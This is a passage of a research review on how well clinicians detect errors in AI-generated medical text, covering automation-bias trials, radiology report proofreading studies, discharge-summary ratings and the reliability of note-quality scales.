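The best-known experiment in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography*, which Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists used the standard BI-RADS scale to rate how suspicious the findings in 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Sánchez reports that inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when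 the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Nearly a third of those 40 suggestions were wrong, far more than in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. The drop is so large that some of it very likely carries over to practice, but how much is unknown.

The source of the advice may matter less than the term "automation bias" implies. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether it was labelled as coming from an AI or from a human expert.

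### Training and experience

The 20 hours of training in Qazi's trial did not prevent the harm. Most hospitals are likely to give clinicians much less before introducing an AI scribe, so a short course on hallucinations looks like a weak safeguard. However, Sánchez points out that the trial had no untrained group. We therefore can't tell whether untrained physicians would have lost the same 14 points or more.

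A study of medical students has the same gap. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's abilities and limits, then had them rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds but not whether the change was for the better.

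*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) adds evidence that clinical experience helps. In the study, 20 radiology residents received written reports of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong, early-stage residents' accuracy in choosing what to do next fell from 77.3% to 45.3%, while advanced residents' accuracy barely changed (90.7% to 89.3%). The exact figures are unreliable because each group had only ten residents, but the difference between the groups is large.

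Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a bigger study with similar results, published by Orson Xu and colleagues in Nature Medicine in August 2026. Nearly 800 people diagnosed skin conditions with an AI tool that explained its reasoning. Wrong advice with a fluent explanation lowered laypeople's accuracy by about 21%, while primary care physicians' accuracy held steady. This is evidence against the idea that doctors follow whatever an AI tells them, but physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

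Doctors may continue to misplace trust in a tool as they use it for longer, even when they can see the results of its mistakes. DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026) reports experiments in which an AI wrongly labelled patients with an invented disease as highly or weakly sensitive to a drug. Doctors saw how the patients fared and still judged the drug more effective in those labelled "highly sensitive", although it worked equally well in both groups. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, the underlying paper, acknowledges that doctors in practice have far more information about each patient.

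### Adding a stated accuracy and a coloured light

After the mammography experiment, Dratsch suggested showing users the probability that each AI output is right, according to the Radiological Society of North America. Qazi's group tested a similar idea in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial reported in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time both groups received advice with deliberate errors in three cases, and one group also saw a nudge, a prompt that steers attention without restricting choices.

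The nudge had two parts. Its registry record, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, says that a line at the top of the advice panel stated ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. Below it, a coloured signal showed how far to trust the advice on that particular case. Three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the advice, and the average determined the colour:

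- red if the average was below ChatGPT's stated accuracy
- orange if it was above that but below 100%
- green only if all three models gave 100%

For example, suppose the stated accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 65% average 75%, so the light is red. If the last rating were 95%, the average would be 85% and the light would be orange.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be trivial or quite large. The gain is about half the size of the 14-point harm in the GPT-4o trial, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the trials used different models and different physicians. The nudge trial also had no group with sound advice on every case, so it's unknown how much harm there was to undo. The same physicians saw both the accuracy figure and the coloured light, so the trial can't show whether the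 light added anything.

The benefit also depends on how often the advice is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that a warning raises scores by 20 points on cases with wrong advice but lowers them by 5 points on the others, because physicians reject some good advice. If half the advice is wrong, as in the trial, the average score rises by 7.5 points. If one case in 20 has wrong advice, the average falls by almost 4 points. The coloured light is meant to avoid this problem by singling out the bad advice, but whether it can do so depends on its accuracy.

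### When the confidence signal is wrong

A confidence signal can fail by showing green or orange on wrong advice, or red on sound advice. Averaging three models' ratings reduces the effect of one model's mistake, but not of a mistake that all three share. One of the three, GPT-5.1, had also written the advice they were rating. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were consistently more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. For some wrong answers, their confidence was close to zero when the answer came from the user and up to 60% when it was presented as their own.

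Planted errors are probably an easy test for such a signal. The researchers altered advice on cases that leading models may well have been able to solve, so the three raters had a good chance of getting the answer right. In practice, an LLM often gives wrong advice because it can't solve the case, and other LLMs may not be able to solve it either. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and Islam (2026) tested LLMs on 500 medical questions. In one setting they removed the correct option, so the right response was to decline to answer, but some models still chose wrong options with high confidence.

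People rarely notice that a confidence figure is too high. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) had 126 people identify cities from photographs with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI displayed an average confidence of 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. In the group shown the inflated figure, only 26% realised it was too high. That group followed wrong advice 41% of the time, compared with 28% in the group shown the accurate figure, and gained less from the AI overall. The group shown the low figure rejected more good advice. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants about the miscalibration and gave them feedback. Most then recognised the overconfidence and followed less wrong advice, but they also rejected more correct advice, so their results did not improve significantly. Identifying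 cities is very different from practising medicine, but there is no obvious reason why a busy doctor with little feedback would be better at spotting an inflated figure.

Citations can mislead in the same way. Chanda and colleagues asked their physicians whether the cited passages supported the LLM's answer. When the LLM was wrong and no passage seemed to support it, physicians who had first answered correctly kept their answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When at least one passage seemed to support the wrong answer, they kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the misleading citations at random, so physicians who were already unsure may have been more likely to see support in them.

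### From diagnostic advice to documents

The trials show that wrong AI text can make trained physicians' work worse even when they are free to ignore it. This finding applies best to documents that require similar diagnostic judgement, such as the reply about the child with ketoacidosis. The effect may be worse for drafts. A physician can form an opinion on a case before opening the chatbot's advice, but someone editing a draft may read the AI's version first, and Xu and colleagues found more deference in that order.

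The results apply less well to notes of a visit, which doctors can check against their own memory. But physicians in the trials had about 12 minutes per case, probably far more than a busy doctor spends checking a note.

There is little evidence from working clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, compared notes by doctors who had received a chatbot's report with notes by doctors who had not. A classifier could barely tell them apart, which is some evidence that the doctors weren't simply copying the chatbot. The comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught an error in its report.

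Omissions may be a problem for confidence signals as well as for readers. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Their median sensitivity for cancers that the AI had failed to mark fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it suggests that people search less thoroughly where a tool has marked nothing. A confidence signal for a document would also have to show where the problem is, since one colour for a whole note gives the reader little to act on. Software can flag individual sentences, but that doesn't help with omissions.

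## Radiologists asked to search reports for errors

The physicians in Biro's simulation and Qazi's trials were busy answering patients or solving cases. A fairer test of expert review gives specialists time and asks them only to look for mistakes. Several studies have given radiologists this task. Radiology reports suit it well because they usually describe what the scan shows (the findings) and then what it means (the impression), so a reader can check one against the other.

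### Four radiologists and 300 altered reports

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) used reports with known errors to test software that scores AI-written radiology reports. The researchers started with 100 CT reports, half of the chest and half of the abdomen and pelvis. The LLM Claude Opus 4.8 rewrote each report three times and planted up to seven errors in each version. All the errors were meant to be clinically significant.

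Two of four board-certified radiologists then read each of the 300 versions without knowing which errors the LLM had inserted. They compared each version with the original report, not with the CT images. They logged every error they found and recorded whether each one would change the patient's treatment or follow-up.

| Errors planted | Versions | Errors logged per reading | Logged hallucinations graded insignificant |
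| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 0.1 | – |
| 1–2 | 84 | 1.3 | 83% |
| 3–4 | 100 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 5–7 | 100 | 4.2 | 65% |

The LLM planted 1,072 errors, and two people read each version, so there were 2,144 chances to find one. The radiologists logged 1,579 errors in the flawed versions, or 74% of that number. This only approximates the catch rate, because it compares totals without matching each logged error to a planted one, and a radiologist might have missed a planted error and logged something else. Such stray errors were probably rare, since the radiologists logged only three errors in 32 readings of the clean versions. If they logged stray errors at the same rate in the flawed versions, the figure falls to about 71%, still roughly twice the catch rate for message drafts in Biro's simulation.

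Corbière and colleagues also found a rank correlation of 0.70 between the number of errors planted in a report and the number logged. This does not mean that radiologists found 70% of the errors. The measure is Kendall's tau-b, which is based on every possible pair of reports. A pair is concordant if the report with more planted errors also has more logged errors, and discordant if it has fewer. Then

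tau-b = (C − D) / √((C + D + P)(C + D + L))

where C and D are the numbers of concordant and discordant pairs, P is the number of pairs tied only on planted errors, and L is the number tied only on logged errors. A value of 1 means that both counts put the reports in the same order. A radiologist who logged one, two and three errors in reports containing two, four and six would score 1 despite missing half of them.

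Two radiologists' error counts for the same reports correlated at 0.69, about as closely as a radiologist's count correlated with the number of errors planted. Agreement was higher on hallucinations (0.82) than on omissions (0.66), although the confidence intervals just touch. The correlation was only 0.40 for the number of significant errors.

### Why most hallucinations seemed unimportant

Hallucinations made up 57% of the logged errors, and the radiologists graded 71% of them insignificant. Corbière and colleagues explain that an added finding is often benign. If a report invents a simple kidney cyst, for example, doctors would probably treat the patient no differently, because such cysts are common and usually harmless. An invented lung mass, however, could lead to more scans or a biopsy. The LLM had apparently followed its instructions using a broader definition of significance than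 the radiologists did.

Finding an error and deciding that it matters are therefore separate steps in a review. The radiologists had 2,144 chances to find an error that the plan classed as significant, and they marked 460 errors as significant. A hospital that acted only on errors marked significant would have responded to about one in five. That might be sensible if most of the others were harmless, but the low agreement between radiologists suggests that whether an error is judged significant depends a good deal on who reads the report.

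### Twelve radiologists without a reference report

Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, gave twelve radiologists the harder task of finding errors in 100 emergency reports without the images or a correct version to compare. Humans had written the reports in Chinese, and the researchers had planted 64 errors in half of them. The errors included wrong words, misspellings, left-right confusion, and 12 omissions.

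The radiologists caught between five and 11 of the 12 omissions, or 42% to 92%, with a mean of 61.8%. (The abstract gives one resident 25%, but the detailed results list five out of 12.) Pooling the readers at each level of seniority shows a large difference:

| Readers | All errors caught | Omissions caught | Reports with a false alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four senior radiologists | 81% | 75% | 2–5% |
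| Four attendings (qualified specialists) | 68% | 67% | 4–8% |
| Four residents (in training) | 45% | 44% | 2–5% |

The senior radiologists caught far more errors than the residents without raising more false alarms, so they seem to have been better at telling errors from correct text, not just more willing to flag it. The omission figures are less certain than you would expect from the number of readings, because all twelve radiologists were tested on the same 12 omissions.

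Readers could also detect these omissions from the report alone. In one example of the type, the findings describe a thickened sinus lining with fluid, but the impression reads "Normal study", a contradiction that a careful reader can spot without the scan. If the findings had also left out the sinuses, nothing in the report would have looked wrong. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, treat this as easier than noticing that a fact is missing entirely. The 61.8% is therefore a poor guide to how often a clinician would notice that an AI scribe had left out apixaban.

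Seeing examples of errors may help readers find them. Six of the radiologists worked under conditions meant to match those of an LLM given only instructions, and the other six under conditions meant to match those of an LLM also given six sample reports, five of them with errors. The second group caught 70% of all errors, and the first caught 59%. If the second group did see the samples, as the design implies, knowing what to look for may explain some of the difference. But the groups contained different people, and they caught almost the same number of omissions (45 of 72 chances against 44 of 72).

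Results vary widely in other proofreading studies, so asking readers to search for errors doesn't guarantee a high catch rate. RSNA's *GPT-4 Matches Radiologists in Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2024) describes an earlier experiment with 150 errors planted in 200 reports, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% and attendings caught 80.0%. Shen and colleagues also cite a study of head CT reports in which human readers caught only 33% to 69% of factual errors.

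A second reader might help. Shen and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of readers, and kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.66. Suppose two radiologists each catch two-thirds of the errors, and kappa describes how far they catch the same ones. Together they would catch about 88% at a kappa of 0.02, because their misses are almost independent, but only about 74% at 0.66, because they mostly miss the same errors. These percentages are calculated, not measured, because the radiologists in the study worked alone.

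### Radiologists correcting AI drafts

Radiologists must check that a report matches the scan as well as proofread its text. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) describes a small pilot that tested the whole task. One board-certified radiologist and two residents wrote reports on 20 chest CT scans with the images open. They started some reports from a simulated AI draft and others from a standard template describing a normal scan. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the drafts. An independent radiologist checked the final reports for clinically significant errors.

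Reports based on AI drafts averaged 0.27 significant errors, compared with 0.38 for those based on the template. That is about 8 errors in 30 reports versus 11 in 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Median reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds.

The same readers worked both ways, a strength that Biro's simulation lacked. But the study is too small to show that the drafts were safe, and it doesn't report what share of the planted errors the readers caught. About 15 of the 30 drafts would have contained planted errors, so there were between 15 and 45 to find. If most of those errors were significant, the readers must have removed many of them, because only about eight significant errors from any source remained. The software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false, which would have drawn attention to hallucinations but not to omissions. Four of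 the researchers worked part-time for a radiology AI company that one of them had co-founded.

Evidence from clinical use is also fairly reassuring. In a study of AI-drafted X-ray reports described by Physics World, radiologists later issued corrections to 17 reports written with AI and 16 written without it. Because corrections cover only the errors that somebody noticed, the researchers also had second radiologists review 800 imaging studies, half of them AI-assisted. The researchers concluded that the drafts saved time without reducing clinical quality.

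Radiologists may check drafts less as they get used to them. Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports* describes an experiment in which five radiologists used AI drafts for 756 chest X-rays. Reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds, and the share of drafts they approved without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2% over the study. The researchers saw this as a sign of growing confidence, which may or may not have been justified.

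### Which conditions might raise the catch rate

None of these studies gave the same texts to similar readers with and without an instruction to search, so the instruction's effect can only be inferred by comparing experiments that also differed in their readers, documents and errors. A person whose only task is to find mistakes plausibly reads more suspiciously than one who is trying to finish a report. In routine work, clinicians have a duty to check the draft, but they are usually trying to finish it too.

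Having a correct text to compare may have mattered even more. Corbière's radiologists had the original report beside each altered version, so they could compare two documents instead of answering a hard question about a patient. Clinicians almost never have a correct report to compare in routine work, because if they did, they wouldn't need the draft. An AI scribe's transcript is the closest substitute, but it is longer and less organised than a finished report. Even with the source alongside, reviewers caught 50.4% of omissions in one case among the human results that Fox and colleagues collected.

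Shen's results offer some indirect evidence that errors are easier to catch in shorter reports. Pooled across the twelve readers, the catch rate was about 71% for X-ray reports and 59% for CT and MRI reports, which tend to be longer. Ten of the twelve did better on the X-ray reports. But CT and MRI reports also describe more complicated findings, so length may not be the cause.

The evidence that specialist knowledge helps is stronger, because seniority made a large difference in the same study. In routine work, the person who signs the text often has this knowledge, since a radiologist signs the radiology report and the doctor who saw the patient signs the note. But a resident may correct the draft, and residents in the study missed more than half of the errors.

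More time probably helps up to a point, but the differences between studies are hard to explain. Shen's radiologists spent 109 to 193 seconds on each report, several times as long as the radiologists with AI-drafted X-ray reports, who also had to read the images. Yet the fastest reader in the earlier proofreading experiment averaged about 25 seconds per report, and the senior radiologists and attendings in that experiment caught more errors than Shen's did. The difficulty of the reports and the errors may have mattered more than the time spent.

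Errors were also unusually common in the proofreading tests. They appeared in half of Shen's reports and in 284 of Corbière's 300 versions, so the readers would soon have learned to expect them. In *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had LLMs screen 1,000 ordinary radiology reports, and human reviewers confirmed 14 errors. The true number was probably higher, since people checked only what the LLMs flagged, but a reader could still read many such reports without finding an error.

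AI drafts of CT reports may be different. On one set of chest scans, Corbière's software counted an average of 1.67 significant errors per report for the best model. Errors that frequent might keep a radiologist alert, but they would also give the radiologist less reason to use the draft.

Before adopting an AI scribe, hospitals could recreate most of these conditions by giving experienced clinicians a sample of its notes to check, along with the transcripts, examples of common errors and enough time to search. Few busy clinics could do the same for every note.

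## What expert quality ratings measure: discharge summaries and clinical notes

The radiologists in the proofreading studies had to name each mistake. In most expert evaluations of AI-written text, readers only score the text, often from 1 to 5, for qualities such as accuracy or completeness. These scores are quick to collect and easy to compare, but readers can give them without having found the text's errors.

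### One hundred discharge narratives

In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), reviewers both rated the texts and listed their errors, so the two methods can be compared directly. The researchers randomly chose 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). For each stay, a physician had already written a discharge narrative, the part of the summary that recounts the illness and its treatment. GPT-4 Turbo, a model long since surpassed, wrote a second narrative from the notes of the stay.

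Twenty-two senior physicians reviewed the narratives without being told who or what had written them. Fourteen were hospitalists, who look after patients on the wards. For each stay, two hospitalists separately checked both narratives against the full set of notes and listed every inaccuracy, omission and hallucination. They scored each error's potential for harm from 0 to 7, where 1 means distress or inconvenience, 4 means permanent harm and 7 means death. They also gave each narrative an overall harm score. The other eight physicians worked in primary care or nursing facilities, which usually receive such summaries. Two of these eight and the two hospitalists rated each narrative's quality.

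| Average score or count | LLM | Physician |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall quality (1–5) | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| Concision (1–5) | 4.01 | 3.70 |
| Coherence (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.01 |
| Comprehensiveness (1–5) | 3.72 | 4.13 |
| Errors per narrative | 2.91 | 1.82 |
| Harm per error (0–7) | 1.35 | 1.34 |
| Harm of the whole narrative (0–7) | 0.84 | 0.36 |

The reviewers had no significant preference between the LLM's narratives and the physicians'. The difference in overall quality could be due to chance and is unlikely to be large, with a rough 95% confidence interval, ignoring the pairing, of about −0.25 to 0.05 points. Yet the LLM's narratives contained 60% more errors. Omissions made up about four-fifths of that gap, averaging 1.75 per narrative for the LLM and 0.86 for the physicians. Hallucinations were about equally common in both.

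The overall harm score, however, was more than twice as high for the LLM, although both averages were below 1, the score for distress or inconvenience. Since the average error was equally harmful in both sets, the LLM's higher score may simply reflect its larger number of errors. The researchers concluded that LLM-written narratives may be viable after human review, which seems fair for stays of this length.

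### How an overall rating can hide an error

The reviewers rated the LLM's narratives as less comprehensive but more concise and coherent than the physicians'. These three scores average 3.96 for the LLM and 3.95 for the physicians. The reviewers rated overall quality separately rather than averaging the scores, but a reader who likes a short, clear text may well forgive what it leaves out. Omissions also shorten a text, so they can lower its comprehensiveness score while raising its concision score.

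A Dutch hospital study, *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, found the same trade-off using a total score that was an actual sum of the ratings. Eight clinicians rated 292 pairs of summaries for completeness, correctness and conciseness without knowing who wrote them. The median total was 14 out of 15 for both the LLM and the physicians. But the two clinicians reviewing each summary both trusted 95.5% of the physicians' summaries and only 85.3% of the LLM's. They rejected nine of the LLM's summaries. Nine bad summaries out of 292 can hardly change the median, because it is the middle value.

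Means are only slightly more sensitive to bad results. Suppose reviewers give 97 summaries a quality score of 4 and give three others a 1 because they notice a dangerous error in each. The average is only 0.09 points lower than if all 100 had scored 4. That is smaller than the difference in the UCSF comparison that could have been due to chance.

Very different sets of narratives can also have the same average harm score. A mean of 0.84 could come from 100 narratives that each risk a little inconvenience, or from 12 that could kill the patient and 88 that are harmless. The LLM's narratives were closer to the first case, but you can't tell that from the mean, only from the individual scores, of which just one was 4 or more overall.

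Averaging across reviewers can also hide errors. If one reviewer notices that a narrative omits a blood thinner and scores its overall harm as 4, and the other misses the omission and gives 0, the average is 2. This may be why none of the physicians' narratives at UCSF scored 4 or more for overall harm, even though they contained five errors with harm scores of 4 or more. The reviewers may instead have felt that one dangerous error did not make the whole text dangerous. Either way, a hospital that kept only the overall scores would not have known about those five errors.

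The quality ratings and the error lists may differ partly because half of the ratings came from physicians who had not been asked to list errors. Those physicians might have rated the LLM's narratives lower if they had been asked.

### Checking emergency summaries item by item

Reviewers can also answer specific questions about each part of a text instead of giving an overall rating. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, tested this approach on 100 visits to UCSF's emergency department. GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5-turbo each summarized the clinicians' notes, which were typically about 800 words long. Two emergency medicine residents then checked each summary for inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions. They did this for ten aspects of the visit, including allergies, examination findings and the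 plan, so each summary had 30 checks. They settled disagreements by consensus, with a senior physician's help if necessary.

Expert reviewers found hallucinations in 42% of GPT-4's summaries, omissions in 47% and inaccuracies in 10%. Only a third had no errors. These figures are for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 and are a poor guide to current models.

The figures also partly overstate the problem for GPT-4, because the researchers had removed identifying details from the notes and the model sometimes filled the gaps with a guess. These guesses account for 15 of the 48 hallucinations that the researchers sorted into types. They also account for the most dangerous error, a statement that the patient had vertigo, probably from a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine. A hospital that gave the model complete notes would avoid those gaps. Other hallucinations were unrelated to redaction,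 including 11 mentions of specialist follow-up that nobody had arranged.

The item-by-item results are more useful than a quality score because they show where the errors are. Most hallucinations were in the plan or the descriptions of other events of the visit, and omissions were most common in the examination findings. A clinician with little time could check those parts first. The average harm score across all errors, by contrast, was only 0.57 out of 7, even though the stroke error scored 6.

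The residents initially agreed on 95.8% of their verdicts about inaccuracies, 93.6% about hallucinations and 91.9% about omissions. But the researchers probably counted each of the ten parts separately, and most parts contain no error, so much of this agreement could be due to chance. If each resident reported omissions in 6% of the parts, for example, they would agree 88.7% of the time by chance, and 91.9% agreement would give a kappa of only about 0.28. Two reviewers can therefore produce a detailed list of errors and still disagree a lot about which errors should be on it.

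### PDQI-9 and its reliability

The Physician Documentation Quality Instrument, or PDQI-9, is a widely used scale for rating clinical notes. The rater judges whether a note is up to date, accurate, thorough, useful, organised, comprehensible, succinct, synthesised (reflecting an understanding of the patient) and internally consistent. Each item gets 1 to 5 points, so the total ranges from 9 to 45.

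Every item has equal weight, whatever the consequences for the patient. If an otherwise perfect note lists ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the rater lowers the accuracy score from 5 to 1, the total is still 41 out of 45. A note that is slightly untidy, wordy, repetitive and hard to follow might get the same total without endangering anyone.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes PDQI-9 as having high inter-rater reliability on clinician-written notes, the kind it was designed for. A 2017 study by Walker and colleagues found low reliability. It compared emergency department notes written with and without human scribes, so it tests the scale rather than AI. Its two raters' total scores for the same 220 notes had a correlation of 0.07, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none, as Fox, Markham and colleagues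 (2026) note in *One note in three*. One note got 18 points from one rater and 41 from the other.

Scores on the nine items did correlate closely with each other (internal consistency was 0.93 out of a maximum of 1), so a rater who found a note well organised usually found it accurate and useful too. The raters may have formed a general impression of each note and scored every item to match. One rater gave every note 4 for accuracy, because it was impossible to judge accuracy without having been at the consultation.

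This result may not apply to every use of PDQI-9. The raters had no training and spent two to four minutes on each note, whereas the raters who helped to develop the scale had the patient's full record and took seven to ten minutes. Correlations are also low when the notes are all about equally good, because there is little real difference to detect. But similar quality can't be the whole explanation, because all nine raters scored four notes that the researchers had picked as examples of good and poor quality, and the scores didn't separate the good from the poor.

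More raters make an average more reliable. If any two raters correlate at r, and their errors are independent, then the average scores of two panels of k raters correlate at

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With r = 0.07, the average rating from a panel of six would have a reliability of only 0.31. Reaching 0.8, a common target, would take about 53 raters per panel. Having that many clinicians read each note is impractical, so it would probably be better to train the raters.

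### Newer evidence on agreement

Some newer studies report much better agreement but often measure something else. Fox and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison by Palm and colleagues, who worked for an AI scribe vendor. Two specialists scored each note with PDQI-9, and in some specialties their agreement was above 0.7 on a measure called r_WG. It compares the variance of the ratings of one note with the variance expected from random answers, which is 2 on a five-point scale. If one rater gives 4 and the other gives 5, the variance is 0.5 and r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2, or 0.75. So two raters who never choose the same score can have a high r_WG as long as they stay within a point of each other. They can do this by giving every note a 4 or a 5, even if they can't tell a good note from a bad one.

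*Clinicians Created a Tool to Grade Medical AI* (Yesil, 2026) describes OMNI, a rating tool that researchers developed from 69 publications and the advice of 23 specialists. It covers ten qualities, including accuracy, safety and empathy, with four-point scales and detailed instructions. Fifteen clinicians used it to score 200 AI outputs and 50 replies by physicians on Reddit. On average, pairs of clinicians chose the same score between 30.8% and 53.4% of the time, compared with 25% expected from random choices.

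When the researchers merged the scores into broader categories, agreement rose to between 59.3% and 79.6%. Gwet's AC2 ranged from 0.49 to 0.80. Like kappa, AC2 corrects for chance agreement, but it can give partial credit for near misses and is less distorted when most scores fall in one category. The clinicians agreed fairly well at the upper end of the range, but at the lower end pairs still disagreed about the broad category four times in ten. The outputs included images and videos as well as text, so these figures may not apply to clinical notes.

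The best results come from the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument (PDSQI-9), a scale made for AI summaries of patient records. According to WisBusiness' *UW researchers build AI ‘judge’ to grade AI-written patient summaries* (2026), seven physicians used it to answer more than 8,000 questions about summaries of real records, and their scores agreed closely. Each review took about ten minutes. The article is a press release from the institution that developed the scale, but it suggests that Walker's result is not inevitable. It doesn't show how many errors the physicians missed.

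### Thirty raters and eleven AI scribes

Unreliable ratings of individual notes can still give a reliable average. University of Washington's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues at the US Veterans Health Administration. They recorded five primary care visits with actors as patients. Eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, including physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from the recordings. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from AI, scored them with a modified PDQI-9 that has ten items and a maximum of 50 points.

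Human notes scored higher than AI notes in all five cases and on all ten items. The largest gap was in a back pain case, where human notes averaged 43.8 points and AI notes averaged 20.3, according to epocrates.

This result is compatible with poor agreement about individual notes. The Hospitalist reports that six raters evaluated three human notes and 11 AI notes for each case, which makes 18 ratings of human notes and 66 of AI notes. If each rating were off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 8 points, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 2 points (√(8²/18 + 8²/66)), so a gap of 23.5 points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. The same raters scored both kinds of notes, so a strict rater who took 5 points off every note would not change the gap between humans and AI.

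The size of the gap is harder to interpret. The back pain recording had background noise, and, according to NEJM Clinician, two other recordings had accented speech and one had people speaking through masks. The human note-takers heard the same recordings, so the comparison was fair, but the gap might be much smaller in clinics with good microphones. The study covered only five visits. The human note-takers also knew they were in a study and may have written better notes than they would in a busy clinic. Nobody edited the AI notes, so the scores are for drafts rather than notes a clinician would sign.

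The gaps were smaller on two safety-related items. Awesome Capital (2026), a blog that reposted a press report of the study, gives them as 0.9 points for freedom from hallucinations and 0.7 for freedom from bias. These points measure impressions and can't be converted into a number of false statements, so the smaller gap on hallucinations doesn't show that the scribes rarely hallucinated.

Another experiment found a smaller average difference and similar disagreement between raters. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025) had seven British GPs write 70 invented patient records. GPT-4 and a GP each summarised every record, and three other GPs from the group rated both summaries. The GPs' summaries averaged 7.39 out of 10 and GPT-4's averaged 7.00, a statistically significant difference of 0.39. But two ratings of the same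 GP-written summary typically differed by about 2 points.

The raters in that experiment were supposed to be blind to the author, but they identified the author correctly 89.8% of the time. Their scores may therefore partly reflect what they thought of AI. The same could be true in Reddy's study and at UCSF, where the physicians' narratives contained more abbreviations and more visible redactions, which could have revealed who wrote them.

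### Liking a tool and trusting its text

Satisfaction surveys measure accuracy less directly than quality ratings do, because respondents may not have checked any text against its source. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a study of a tool built into the electronic records of a seven-hospital health system. Of the clinicians surveyed, 97.8% found the tool easy to use.

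The researchers also built an automated detector that splits each summary into single factual claims and looks for support in the patient's record. Across 671 summaries, it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 claims as hallucinations, or about seven per summary. The tool that wrote the summaries used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. That leaves a lot of room for omissions, though it isn't necessarily a fault, since a long record contains many repetitive notes.

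The detector also makes mistakes. In a test on five summaries, physicians disagreed with it on about 3% of claims. The true hallucination rate would be about 9% if all of those disagreements were false alarms and about 15% if all were misses. Five summaries are too few to establish the rate, but it would have to be far below either figure before a clinician could rely on the text unchecked.

The clinicians seem to have known this, since only 45.9% were comfortable relying on the tool with little verification, and 45.3% expected it to make them more efficient. A health system that reported only the first survey result would have misrepresented both its clinicians' opinion and the tool's accuracy. A survey is the right way to find out whether clinicians find a tool easy to use, but someone has to check the tool's output to learn how often it invents details.

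### Choosing a measure for the question

Ratings are good evidence about qualities a reader can experience directly, such as whether a note is clear, well organised and short enough to use. They can also show which of two products writes better notes on average, if the same raters score both products' notes from the same visits and there are enough visits. This is why Reddy's study is persuasive despite the flaws in PDQI-9.

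To find out whether a draft is safe to sign, a hospital needs reviewers who have the source, work through a fixed list of items, and record each error with its potential for harm. The hospital should look at the worst errors as well as the average. This kind of review takes longer than filling in a five-point scale, and the result still depends on what the reviewers were told to count as an error.

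## Counting errors in three AI scribes: how the standard changes the result

Reviewing the same notes under different instructions can show how much the definition of an error affects the count. Fox and colleagues did this in *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial AI scribes published in August 2026. They found errors in 31.3% of the notes under a strict standard, and in 96.5% of a sample of those notes when they relaxed it.

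### From 142 consultations to 618 findings

The 142 consultations involved no real patients. British clinicians interviewed actors in 57, another 45 were simulated visits to American clinics, and the researchers wrote the other 40. Two of the scribes worked from recordings. The third, Scribe A, worked from transcripts and produced two versions of each note, which brought the total to 565 notes.

LLMs did nearly all of the reviewing, in three steps:

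1. Claude Opus 5 compared each note with its transcript in twelve separate passes. Eleven passes each looked for one kind of mistake, such as a wrong dose, and the twelfth looked for anything else. Together they produced 13,678 candidate errors.
2. The same model rated the importance of each candidate, and the researchers kept the 5,898 with a medium or high rating.
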